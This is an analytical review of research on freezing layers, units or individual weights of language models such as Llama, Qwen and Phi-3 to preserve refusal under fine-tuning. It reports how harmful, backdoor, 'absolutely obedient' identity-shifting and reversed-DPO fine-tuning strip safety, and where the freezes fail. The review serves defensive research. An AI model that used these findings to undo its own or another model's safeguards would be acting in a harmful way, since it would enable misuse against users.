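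Something similar may have happened in Qwen-2 and Llama. In both models, copying the original set reproduced only a little over 60% of the rise in the unsafe rate caused by full fine-tuning. The rest of the rise required changes to other weights, so those weights were already contributing without any freezing. When Lee and colleagues froze whole layers, the unfrozen matrices changed more. Under the largest freeze in one series, the total update shrank to 0.55 times its size without freezing, but the average update per unfrozen matrix grew to 1.57 times its size without freezing.

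One more transplant could separate the two possibilities. It would give the replacement-set weights in the aligned model the values they reached in the original attack, which had no freeze. If the model became about as unsafe as before, the pathway was already in use. If it stayed mostly safe, the freeze had caused training to change those weights differently or by a larger amount. Poppi and colleagues had both fine-tuned models but report no such test.

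If the second pathway is already active in an ordinary attack, a provider could find it in advance by looking further down the SIL ranking and freeze it too. If it appears only in response to the freeze, the provider could not find it until someone fine-tuned the model with the freeze in place.

### How many safety-related weights remain

Poppi and colleagues also conclude that very few weights carrying safety-related information remain after the freeze. If this were true, defenders might be able to close the remaining pathways by freezing those few weights as well. The evidence is that agreement between the five language lists rises from 45.8% to 99.9% on Qwen-2. The argument is that with the most important weights frozen, all five languages have to draw on the same small remainder.

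High agreement between the lists means that the scoring examples in different languages rank the same weights highest. It does not measure how many safety-related weights are left, because each list contains exactly 20% of the weights by construction, however many of them affect safety.

Llama's results before the freeze weaken the inference further. After the English attack, its lists shared 97.9% of their entries even though every weight was free to change, so near-total overlap can occur without a freeze using up the important weights. After the French and Hindi attacks, the lists shared only 59.5% and 57.0%. The aligned model was the same in all three cases, so these differences must come from the attacks, not from the number of safety-related weights in the model.

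Part of the agreement probably comes from the formula. For each attacked model, the formula multiplies the gradients by the same weight changes in all five lists, so a weight that changed a lot is more likely to make the list in every language. This alone can't explain why agreement rose so sharply on Qwen-2, but it is a reason not to treat the percentage as a count of anything stored in the model.

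The copying result is also evidence against the claim that the freeze covered almost everything relevant to safety. If it had, the replacement set should have been much weaker than the original, but on Llama the two were equally strong. The claim could still be true if a small core of the replacement set produced the whole effect, which could be tested by copying only the top 1% or 5% of that set.

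The scoring already produces gradients for the weights in the model's matrices, so it could also have provided a more direct measure, the frozen weights' share of the total squared gradient. A share close to 1 would support the claim that freezing left little for training to use, at least at the start of the run. A share of 0.5 would predict that training takes about twice as long.

Poppi and colleagues stopped after one round, but a longer experiment could also freeze the original and replacement sets together, fine-tune again, look for a third set, and so on. If each set held 20% of the weights, five rounds would cover the whole model. The round at which the unsafe rate stayed low would show how much of the model has to be frozen before harmful fine-tuning stops working, and how little would then be left for a customer to train.

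## Freezing a band of layers

A freeze of individual weights leaves some free weights in every row of every matrix, so training can still change what each layer computes. A layer that is frozen whole gives the same output for the same input however long the training lasts. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze a few middle layers in each of four models. After fine-tuning on data without harmful content, all four still declined more than 90% of harmful requests, while one unprotected model answered 88% of them. This is the strongest early evidence that freezing works. (The team is not the one behind *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*.)

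### Where harmful and harmless questions separate

The four models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, Google's gemma-2b-it and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. The team put every question into one template that always ends with the same characters, so the hidden state at the last position starts out identical for all questions. By the last layer, that state determines whether the answer opens with a refusal. The states for harmful and harmless questions must therefore separate somewhere in between.

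To find out where, Li and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions and drew 500 random pairs for each comparison. They measured the angle between the two hidden states of a pair at every layer, and computed for layer k

gap(k) = average of [angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, another harmless)]

Subtracting the second angle takes out ordinary differences of topic. In all four models the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened quickly in the middle and then levelled off. The base versions of three of the models, from before their safety training, showed no noticeable gap at any layer. (Microsoft has not released a base version of Phi-3.)

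Li and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the layers that recognise harmful requests, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. It uses an angle, which reduces thousands of numbers to one, and they acknowledge that this loses information. A base model could already represent the difference between harmful and harmless questions in a few directions that barely affect the angle.

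### Finding the edges of the band

The layers where the gap grows fastest roughly mark the band. To find its edges, the team multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor slightly above 1, so that they contributed more to the hidden state. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.2 cut the number of AdvBench requests it tended to answer from 29 to 9, out of 520. But scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so this count could not show whether layer 6 belonged in the band.

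Wrongly refused questions turned out to be a more sensitive measure. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming verb, such as how to kill a computer process. The team collected 721 questions of this kind and counted refusals while moving first the upper edge of the range and then the lower one. Llama-2 refused 169 of them before any scaling. With a factor of 1.15, it refused:

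| Layers scaled (moving the upper edge) | Refusals | Layers scaled (moving the lower edge) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 6–14 | 297 |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

The counts peak at layer 14 for the upper edge and layer 6 for the lower one. Counting layers from 0, the bands are:

| Model | Safety layers | Number of layers |
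|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 7 of 32 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 9 of 32 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 6 of 18 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 5 of 32 |

The choice of factor matters. A factor of 1.05 barely changed the counts, while at 1.5 Llama-3 answered a question about killing time by repeating the same sentences about a smile. In Phi-3, weakening layers 11 to 15 by a factor of 0.8 lowered refusals from 270 to 149, and strengthening them by 1.2 raised refusals to 368. No other range the team tried had as large an effect in either direction.

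The search covers only a few ranges near the starting guess, so a better band could exist elsewhere. It also finds the layers that make a model refuse more when amplified, and these may not be the layers that fine-tuning must change to stop the model from refusing.

In another experiment, the team copied layers 16 to 31 of the aligned Llama-3 into its base version. The answers became more detailed and coherent, but the model still refused nothing, so the aligned upper half was not enough to produce refusal. The team also copied the lower half, which contains the band. This is the more interesting test, but they report only the quality of the answers, not whether the model began to refuse.

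### Fine-tuning around the band

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT, is ordinary fine-tuning with the band frozen. In Llama-2 that leaves 23 of the 32 layers free to change.

Li and colleagues first tested it on three datasets without harmful content, built from a public collection of financial and general conversation. The ordinary dataset had 1,000 examples. The "implicit attack" dataset had 4,000, and every answer opened with an agreeable phrase. The backdoor dataset had 1,500 ordinary examples and 1,500 with a trigger phrase in the instruction and an agreeable opening in the answer. After training, the team measured the share of the 520 AdvBench requests that each model was willing to answer. They call this the harmful rate, and it corresponds to the attack success rate.

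The average over the four models was 2.8% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was:

| Fine-tuning data | No freeze | Band frozen | Individual weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 6.3% | 28.1% |
| Agreeable openings | 60.8% | 5.6% | 59.0% |
| Backdoor | 60.5% | 7.0% | 59.1% |

The paper summarises these results as average rises above the starting rate, in percentage points. With ordinary data, the rise was 3.51 points under SPPFT and 25.53 under full fine-tuning. For backdoor data, the paper gives 4.42 and 57.93, but the rates in its table work out to 4.23 and 57.74. Both of the paper's backdoor figures are 0.19 too high, probably because the team subtracted a slightly wrong starting average, but the error is too small to matter.

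The averages combine runs that differed widely in how much damage there was to prevent. Without a freeze, ordinary data raised Llama-2's rate only to 10.6%, but Llama-3's to 44.4%. With the band frozen, the highest rate in any of the twelve runs was 9.6%. The freeze helped most when Phi-3 was trained on agreeable openings, where the rate was 3.3% with the freeze and 87.7% without it. Harm scores assigned by GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose on average by 0.08 to 0.18 with the freeze and by 0.90 to 2.17 without it, so the result does not depend on how the team counted refusals.

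A freeze could also look successful because the model learned less of everything, which Wei and colleagues did not rule out in their freezing table. Here the team checked for this by comparing the models' answers to 500 unseen questions with reference answers. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the model with the frozen band matched the reference wording slightly better than the fully fine-tuned one. The paper doesn't report this score for the models before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much either version had learned. But the freeze clearly did not reduce performance much on this task.

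### Position or number of frozen weights

The last column of the table comes from a repeat of Wei and colleagues' experiment. For each model, the team froze the same proportion of weights as in SPPFT, but selected them individually by Wei and colleagues' method. Freezing these weights made almost no difference. The repeat is also a control, because it shows that training fewer weights doesn't by itself protect a model.

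Li and colleagues suggest that freezing the individually selected weights failed because those weights are scattered and may have more to do with understanding text than with safety. The second reason is weak, since a whole layer must also contain many weights that have little to do with safety. Scattering seems more important, because it leaves no layer completely frozen.

The team also froze the layers before or after the band. The gemma results are the easiest to read, because its 18 layers divide into three groups of six. This makes each control a matched freeze, meaning one that freezes equally many layers elsewhere:

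| Layers frozen in gemma-2b-it | Ordinary data | Agreeable openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.0% |
| 0–5 | 19.4% | 57.9% |
| 6–11 (the band) | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| 12–17 | 19.8% | 44.4% |

Only freezing the middle group of layers protected the model much. In the other three models, the controls differ in size from the band, but they often freeze more layers, which favours the control. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, Llama-3 answered 37.3% of harmful requests with its top 19 layers frozen, compared with 9.6% with the band's seven layers frozen.

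Some controls did worse than no freeze. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, Llama-2 answered 33.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data, compared with 10.6% without a freeze. Perhaps training changed the band more when it could not change the layers below. The difference could also be chance, as the paper gives one figure per condition and no repeats. The controls cover only ordinary data and agreeable openings, so they don't show whether position matters as much with backdoor or harmful data.

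### Freezing the bottom layers

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) protected Llama-2-7b-chat by freezing a different part of the model. They were studying why models lose old abilities so quickly when they learn new tasks, and suspected that much of the knowledge that seems lost is still there.

Researchers trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 more. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they retrained it on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to at least 96%. The model had kept the facts but no longer used them to answer the questions. Freezing the lowest layers during training on the new people raised its final accuracy on the old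 questions from 11% to 44%.

The safety experiment used ten "identity-shifting" examples from Qi and colleagues, which teach a model to see itself as an absolutely obedient assistant and contain nothing explicitly toxic. Zheng and colleagues then sent AdvBench requests addressed to this obedient persona and counted the share that the model did not refuse. They averaged over three training runs:

| Frozen part of Llama-2-7b-chat | Jailbreak rate |
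|---|---|
| None | 99.80% |
| Input embeddings and lowest 3 layers | 79.61% |
| Input embeddings and lowest 6 layers | 1.15% |

(The input embeddings are the table that turns text into the model's first hidden states.)

Freezing the same six layers, 0 to 5, failed to protect the same model in Li and colleagues' controls. The amount of data is probably the main reason for the difference, since fine-tuning on ten examples leaves much less time to get around a freeze than fine-tuning on 1,000 or 4,000. The kind of data and the frozen embeddings may also have contributed.

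The two freezes that protected Llama-2 have no layer in common. Li and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14, and Zheng and colleagues froze layers 0 to 5. A successful freeze is therefore poor evidence that refusal is located in the frozen layers. It shows only that the fine-tuning tested did not end refusal by changing the unfrozen layers.

Zheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for freezing layers. In a simplified network of L linear layers, where each layer's weights have a norm (a measure of overall size) of at most δ and fine-tuning changes them by at most ε,

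shift in the final output ≤ L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L−1) × size of the input

Each layer that can change adds its own shift, and the layers above pass it on. Freezing six of 32 layers would reduce the first L from 32 to 26 and so lower the limit by 19%, which is far too little to explain a drop from 99.80% to 1.15%. The formula also treats all layers alike, so the case for freezing the bottom ones rests on the team's measurements, in which the changes to the hidden states seemed to start there and grow in the layers above.

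Freezing the bottom layers can also interfere with legitimate training. When the team taught Llama-3 a series of new facts, freezing the lowest six layers throughout reduced its final accuracy from 62.5% to 51.5%. But on a series of eight more familiar tasks, such as summarising meetings and completing code, the same freeze raised the average score from 47.4 to 51.9.

### Harmful examples and attackers who know the defence

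Li and colleagues also tested SPPFT with harmful data, on two of their models. They mixed 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and trained with smaller steps than before, so the rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

| Harmful examples added | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, no freeze | 26.0% | 53.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2, band frozen | 7.9% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
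| Phi-3, no freeze | 59.4% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| Phi-3, band frozen | 8.1% | 23.3% | 78.8% |

With 50 harmful examples, the freeze prevented 73% of the damage to Llama-2 and 87% of the damage to Phi-3, measured from their starting rates. With 200, it prevented 27% and 20%. Llama-2 with the freeze was about as unsafe after 100 harmful examples as it was after 50 without it. This looks like the delay that a partial freeze should cause, and after 200 examples neither model was safe in any useful sense. The freeze still did better at every number of examples than Lisa, a defence that limits how far the weights drift during fine-tuning.

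The team also trained all four models with reversed DPO, which rewards harmful answers over refusals. The average harmful rate was 35.0% without a freeze and 13.3% with the band frozen.

None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adapts the training to it. Li and colleagues assume that a customer attacking a fine-tuning service does not know which layers are frozen, and that the provider filters out openly harmful data. Secrecy matters less than filtering, because gradient descent changes the free layers whether or not the attacker knows which ones they are. Filtering matters because the protection from freezing weakens as the number of harmful examples grows.

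Zheng and colleagues tested only the ten identity-shifting examples. They did not try openly harmful data or more examples, and they say they do not present the freeze as a defence against jailbreaks. Li and colleagues did use harmful data, although Lee and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' tests as limited to backdoor and ordinary data. But Li and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on harmful examples alone with the band frozen. When Lee and colleagues did so in 2026, the freeze did not preserve refusal.

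## Freezing selected units and parameters

Freezing a band of layers protected models from ordinary fine-tuning, while freezing scattered weights barely helped. Two other groups report success with selections finer than a layer. Li and Kim froze rows and columns of weight matrices, and a team at Zhejiang University froze 90% of the individual weights.

### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University proposed the Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis in 2024 and presented a later version at a conference in April 2026. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, the hypothesis holds that a model treats each request as either safe or unsafe and decides which at the start of its answer. Safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model how to choose between the two, which Li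 and Kim interpret as a yes-or-no classification. They think current models learn safety only at this superficial level, which lets users get around it. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to steal money is more likely to comply if the user adds that the money will help people.

Measurements by Lee and colleagues partly support this account. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in six aligned models. Then they fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples and applied the same probe. Across 72 measurements, a harmful request still had a 75% to 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But in 49 of the 72, the scores had shifted past the probe's original cutoff between the two classes, so its accuracy was 60% or less.

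Lee and colleagues also tested three base models without safety training, and these separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as their aligned versions did. So the ability to recognize harmful requests seems to come mostly from pretraining, and safety training teaches the model how to respond to them. The angle measure in the safety-layers experiment did not detect this separation in base models.

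Li and Kim infer that a few components are enough to set up refusal. That may be right, but it is a weak reason to expect that freezing them will preserve refusal. A yes-or-no decision can flip for most harmful requests if their scores shift in the same direction. In the two-weight toy model, the unfrozen weight could cause such a shift by itself.

### Four kinds of unit

Li and Kim look for these components among units. A row of a weight matrix contains all the weights that produce one outgoing number, and is called an output neuron. A column contains all the weights that read one incoming number, and is called an input channel. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each unit has 4,096 weights. The sorting depends on whether a unit matters for safety and whether it matters for general ability:

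| | Matters for general ability | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Matters for safety | complex unit | safety-critical unit |
| Does not | utility-critical unit | redundant unit |

Freezing complex units makes new tasks harder to learn, but leaving them unfrozen lets training change the model's refusal behavior. There may be many of these units, since about half of the weights that Wei and colleagues ranked highest for safety in Llama 2 also ranked highest for utility. Li and Kim use redundant units earlier, during safety training, as an "alignment budget". They put the safety training into these units, which do little else, so that the model loses less of its general ability.

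Li and Kim froze certain safety-critical units during fine-tuning, and the model retained its safety while adapting to new tasks. NC State's account includes no rates of harmful responses and no comparison with freezing the same number of randomly chosen units, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its strength.

Freezing whole units may withstand further training better than freezing scattered weights because a frozen row gives the same output for the same input however long training lasts, whereas even the largest freeze in Wei and colleagues' experiment left more than a thousand free weights in a typical row. A frozen column gives less protection because every row it crosses still has free weights in other columns. Neither kind of unit is isolated from the rest of the model, because training can change the layers below, which alters a frozen row's input, or the rows beside it,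 whose outputs join the same hidden state.

Li and Kim conclude that the neuron is the basic functional unit for safety. Success with freezing alone can't establish this, just as the two layer freezes that protected Llama-2-7b-chat couldn't show where its refusal is located.

### A score for weights that move

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, went back to individual weights with a new importance score. (Weiwei Qi, the lead author, is not the Xiangyu Qi whose team undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples.) They first define a model's safety as

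S(θ) = average of s(y) over harmful requests and the model's answers y

where s(y) is the probability that a judge model assigns to the answer being safe. The score of a weight, called its Expected Safety Impact or ESI, is then

ESI(θᵢ) = | σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ |

The derivative gives the change in safety per unit of movement, and σ, a standard deviation, is a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. A single weight in a single model has only one value, so σ must describe a group of weights, presumably the matrix containing the weight, although the paper doesn't specify this. If so, ESI ranks the weights within each matrix by their derivatives alone.

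This would remove the SNIP score's bias towards large weights. In the earlier example, SNIP ranked a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.4 above a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2. If both weights are in a matrix with a σ of 0.02 and these gradients are the derivatives of S with respect to each weight, their ESI scores are 0.008 and 0.040, so the smaller weight ranks higher.

The derivative is hard to compute because a model writes by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a random draw has no derivative. Qi and colleagues replace each drawn token with a blend of all possible tokens, made up almost entirely of one. A matrix matches the model's tokens to identical ones in the vocabulary of the judge, Llama Guard 3. The judge rates the blended text, and the derivative of its rating can be computed with respect to every weight in the model.

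To check the scores, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-scoring weights. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights raised the share of successful attacks on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%. The share was 37.6% when they chose the 1% by SNIP and 15.6% when they chose it at random. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the top harm score of 5, for full compliance. Incoherent answers would not have met that standard, so the noise must have damaged refusal more than language.

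High scores clustered in the middle layers of ordinary models, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information attention moves between positions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, the high scores shifted towards the late layers.

### Training only the least sensitive tenth

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) is fine-tuning with the high-ESI weights frozen. In the experiment, Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights and trained only the 10% with the lowest scores, although the paper's worked example suggests that SPA might freeze only the top 1%. The result is therefore no evidence that freezing a small critical set is enough.

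They fine-tuned three models on news classification, medical questions and GSM8K's school mathematics, one task at a time. Each run took 1,000 steps of four examples. For comparison, they trained a random 10% of the weights on the same data. Apart from HarmBench, they tested the models on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests with several tricks at once. Averaged over the three tasks, the shares of successful attacks were:

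| Model and test | Before | Random 10% trained | Lowest-ESI 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 15.0% | 25.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, WildJailbreak | 30.5% | 46.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 32.0% | 42.3% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 58.0% | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 13.0% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 36.0% | 52.0% | 37.9% |

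According to the paper's abstract, SPA keeps the loss of safety within 1%. This is nearly right on HarmBench, where harmful compliance rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points across the nine runs. On WildJailbreak, it rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points, so every run exceeded the limit. SPA also can only preserve the safety that a model already has, and Qwen2.5-7B complied fully with 58% of the disguised requests before any fine-tuning.

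The most valuable part of the experiment is the random control, which Wei and colleagues' freezing table lacked. Freezing 90% of the weights at random still let the attack rate rise by about 10 points on HarmBench and 16 on WildJailbreak. Training fewer weights is therefore not enough to keep a model safe, and the choice of weights matters a great deal. SPA also scored slightly higher than the random selection on the fine-tuning task in all nine comparisons, so it did not succeed by learning less. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-3-8B went from 71.1% to 78.0% with SPA and to 77.8% with random weights.

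The result for RSN-Tune is harder to interpret. As the paper describes it, this method trains safety-related weights that don't overlap with those needed for general ability. Fine-tuning on news classification raised Llama-3-8B's HarmBench rate by 8.9 points with RSN-Tune, slightly less than the 10.4 points with random weights, even though training safety-related weights ought to do more damage. Either RSN-Tune identifies those weights poorly, or training them on harmless data isn't especially damaging.

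The experiment has no run with all the weights free, so we know how SPA compares with a random freeze but not how much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning either one prevents.

There are also no repeats with different random seeds, and safety scores can be unstable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variance after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. In a related experiment, Qi and colleagues trained only the top 1% of weights on refusals to make an unaligned Llama-3-8B safer. Their paper gives the resulting HarmBench rate as 5.2% in a table and 9.1% in the text, apparently for the same condition. That gap is larger than any rise under SPA. The advantage over random weights is large enough to survive noise of this size, but the claim about a single percentage point may not hold.

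### Differences from the freeze that failed

SPA and the experiment by Wei and colleagues both freeze individual weights, and their results look opposite. They differ on nearly everything else:

| | Wei and colleagues | Qi and colleagues (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | SNIP or Wanda score, ranked within each row | ESI score |
| Share frozen | about 10% to 67% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning data | 10 to 100 general instructions | 2,000 or 4,000 examples of one task |
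| Random freeze of equal size | not reported | yes |

The share frozen could account for much of the difference. For a small step, the change in safety is about

Σ ∂S/∂θᵢ × Δθᵢ, summed over the free weights

If every free weight has a tiny derivative, this sum stays small whichever way fine-tuning moves the weights. Suppose the derivatives follow a normal distribution around zero and all free weights move equally far. The 10% of weights with the smallest derivatives then account for 0.8% of the total influence over safety, compared with 10% for a random tenth. The measured rises on HarmBench averaged 0.8 and 10.1 points respectively. The similar ratio is probably a coincidence, since real derivatives aren't normally distributed. Under the same assumptions, freezing the 67% of weights with the largest derivatives would leave about 8.7% of the influence free, roughly eleven times as much as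 SPA leaves. Wei and colleagues' freeze probably left more than that, because their scores did not rank weights by derivative.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze different shares of the safety-relevant weights in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned the rest on an ordinary task. They apparently chose the weights with the largest gradients on refusals. They then attacked the model with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing more weights lowered the average attack score, but by less each time. The score was 53.84 with no weights frozen, 33.95 with 10% frozen, 21.44 with 30% and 18.43 with 50%.

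Even the 10% freeze removed over a third of that score, while a freeze of about the same size had no effect in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The reason may be that Kim and colleagues ranked by gradient instead of by a score designed for deletion, but the training data and the tests also differed. They have an interest in the freeze performing poorly, since they present it as an inadequate alternative to their own method. Their comparison also lacks a random freeze.

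The fine-tuning data probably matter at least as much as how much of the model is frozen. SPA's runs used far more examples than Wei and colleagues' but did much less damage, even when the trained weights were chosen at random. Training a model to sort news stories into four categories should do little to change how it responds to harmful requests. Training on general instructions teaches it to comply with whatever it is asked, which is closer to the behaviour that refusal has to override. The gap is also wider because Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, while Qi and colleagues counted only full compliance.

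Separating these explanations would take runs that change one thing at a time. The two most informative would be to test SPA's 90% freeze on the general instructions that defeated Wei and colleagues' freeze, and to test an ESI freeze of 67% on SPA's own tasks. Neither run appears in the papers. An equivalent test of Li and Kim's method would freeze the same number of weights in two ways, once as whole units and once scattered through the matrices.

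### What harmful data could change

No one seems to have independently replicated either method yet. Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it tests neither Li and Kim's units nor the ESI score. There also seem to be no published tests of either method on harmful data. Qi and colleagues used only ordinary tasks, and Li and Kim's claimed result is also about adapting a model to new tasks.

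The argument for SPA is weaker when the fine-tuning data is harmful. Qi and colleagues compute ESI once, on the aligned model, and the derivatives change as the weights move. Ordinary tasks don't consistently push the free weights towards compliance, so the weights' small effects on safety may largely cancel out. Harmful examples would push many of these weights in the same direction, and their small effects can add up. In an 8-billion-parameter model, SPA leaves roughly 800 million weights free, far more than LoRA usually trains. Even if an attacker could eventually defeat SPA, it would still be useful if doing so took enough harmful examples for a provider to notice, which it might. Lee and colleagues tested freezing against harmful training, but they froze whole layers, so their results can't settle whether SPA would withstand it.

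## Testing layer freezing against direct harmful training

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with frozen safety layers on data that contained at least five ordinary examples for every harmful one. Lee and colleagues used only harmful examples. After training on 100 of them with about half or more of the layers frozen, all six of their models refused at most 3% of harmful requests. But Llama-3.1-8B, with the same layers frozen, still refused more than 90% after training on only five harmful examples.

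### Six models and an attacker who knows the freeze

The six aligned models come from four families. Two share a Llama base model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO), two are OLMo-2 models (7B and 13B), and the others are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. The team left out Mistral-7B because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any attack, so there was little refusal to remove.

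Each harmful example pairs a request with an answer that complies, and all of them come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public research dataset. The number of harmful examples, or dose, was 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100. The team ran each main test with three random seeds, which usually changed the choice of training examples, their order and the test prompts. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across these runs.

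Most tests used 100 AdvBench requests. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it was coherent and had a stock refusal phrase near the start. They judged coherence by how predictable the text was to the original model. The team measured the unsafe rate separately with Llama Guard 3.

The attacker in these tests knows which layers are frozen and trains the others, but does not use this knowledge in any other way, such as to choose examples that work especially well against the freeze. An attacker who chose examples this way might need fewer of them.

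The preprint dates from October 2026, and there seem to be no published replies or replications yet.

### Choosing the layers by activation patching

To decide which layers to freeze, Lee and colleagues first attacked each model with no layers frozen and looked for the depth at which they could restore refusal. They did this by activation patching, which replaces one model's hidden state at some layer with another model's.

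They ran the original model and the damaged one on the same text. At a chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's hidden state with the original model's, at every position in the request and at each new token of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers then finished the computation. They repeated this at different layers and counted the refusals.

A layer's only input from the layers below is their hidden states, so patching at layer 15 gives the same answers as a hybrid model that takes layers 0 to 15 from the original and the rest from the damaged model. If the hybrid refuses, the changes fine-tuning made above layer 15 are not enough on their own to end refusal.

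After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, compared with 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18. The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half of the refusal it can restore. Here that is layer 15, and a threshold of a quarter or three quarters gives the same layer.

The refusals depend on what the inserted hidden state represents, and don't occur just because a foreign state disrupts the harmful answer. The team tested this by inserting the original model's hidden state from a different request into the damaged model. When the state came from a harmless request, the damaged model refused at most 10% of the time, whichever layer they patched. A state from another harmful request restored refusals to about 50% at layer 18, compared with 90% to 95% for a state from the same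 request.

On average, the transition depth was close to the middle of the model for Llama, Tulu and both OLMo models, 65% of the way up for Qwen, and 81% for Yi. The team patched only eight layers per model, so these figures could be off by a few layers. The depth also depends on the attack. In all six models it was greater after 100 examples than after the smallest number that worked, although it did not change between 50 and 100. A provider who measured it with a weak attack would freeze too few layers to stop a stronger one.

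Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the bottom up to about the depth at 100 examples. This is stricter than freezing only the published safety layers, which leaves the layers below them free to change.

Patching still can't show whether the freeze will work, because it undoes changes to the lower layers only after training has finished. The upper layers in the hybrid model were trained while the lower layers were also changing, so changes to the upper layers alone did not have to be enough to end refusal. With the lower layers frozen from the start, training can make changes to the upper layers that were unnecessary before.

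### One hundred harmful examples

The team repeated the attack with the lower layers frozen. For comparison, they also ran it with the same number of top layers frozen, which in Llama are layers 14 to 31. In most models the two frozen sets share some middle layers, so the two setups differ mainly in which end of the model can still be trained.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before attack | Refusal after, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, matched freeze |
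|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 (of 32) | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 (of 32) | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 (of 32) | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 (of 40) | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 88–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 (of 48) | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 (of 48) | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

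Refusal fell to between 0% and 6% without a freeze, and freezing the lower layers preserved none of it. The matched freeze did no better in practice, with refusal between 0% and 7%.

The frozen region may have been slightly too small in two models. When OLMo-2-7B was attacked without a freeze, the transition depth was layer 18 in one of three runs, but the freeze stopped at layer 16. In Yi it was layer 40 in two of three runs, and the freeze stopped at layer 39. These gaps can't explain the overall result, because in the other four models the freeze reached the measured depth in every run and refusal disappeared just as completely.

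LoRA doesn't explain the result either, because refusal again ended at 0% to 1% when the team repeated the Llama test with ordinary fine-tuning of all the unfrozen weights. The freeze also did little to hinder learning in this repeat. The final error on the harmful training examples was 0.14 to 0.16 with layers 0 to 17 frozen and 0.13 to 0.17 with no freeze.

The matched freeze slowed learning. With only the bottom 14 layers trainable, the final error was 0.39 to 0.42, yet the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. It lost its refusals long before it had learned the harmful examples well, so a provider can't assume that a freeze protects the model just because training under it goes badly.

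All these attacks trained the model to imitate harmful answers from one dataset. Freezing may work differently against other kinds of harmful training. When Li and colleagues used reversed DPO, their freeze cut the harmful rate by more than half, though their attack was also weaker to begin with.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Freezing the lower layers looks more effective when measured by unsafe rates than by refusal rates. It reduced the unsafe rate in all six models, most of all in OLMo-2-13B, where the rate fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. The matched freeze had little effect on the unsafe rate except in Qwen. The position of the freeze therefore matters for the unsafe rate, even though it made no useful difference to refusal.

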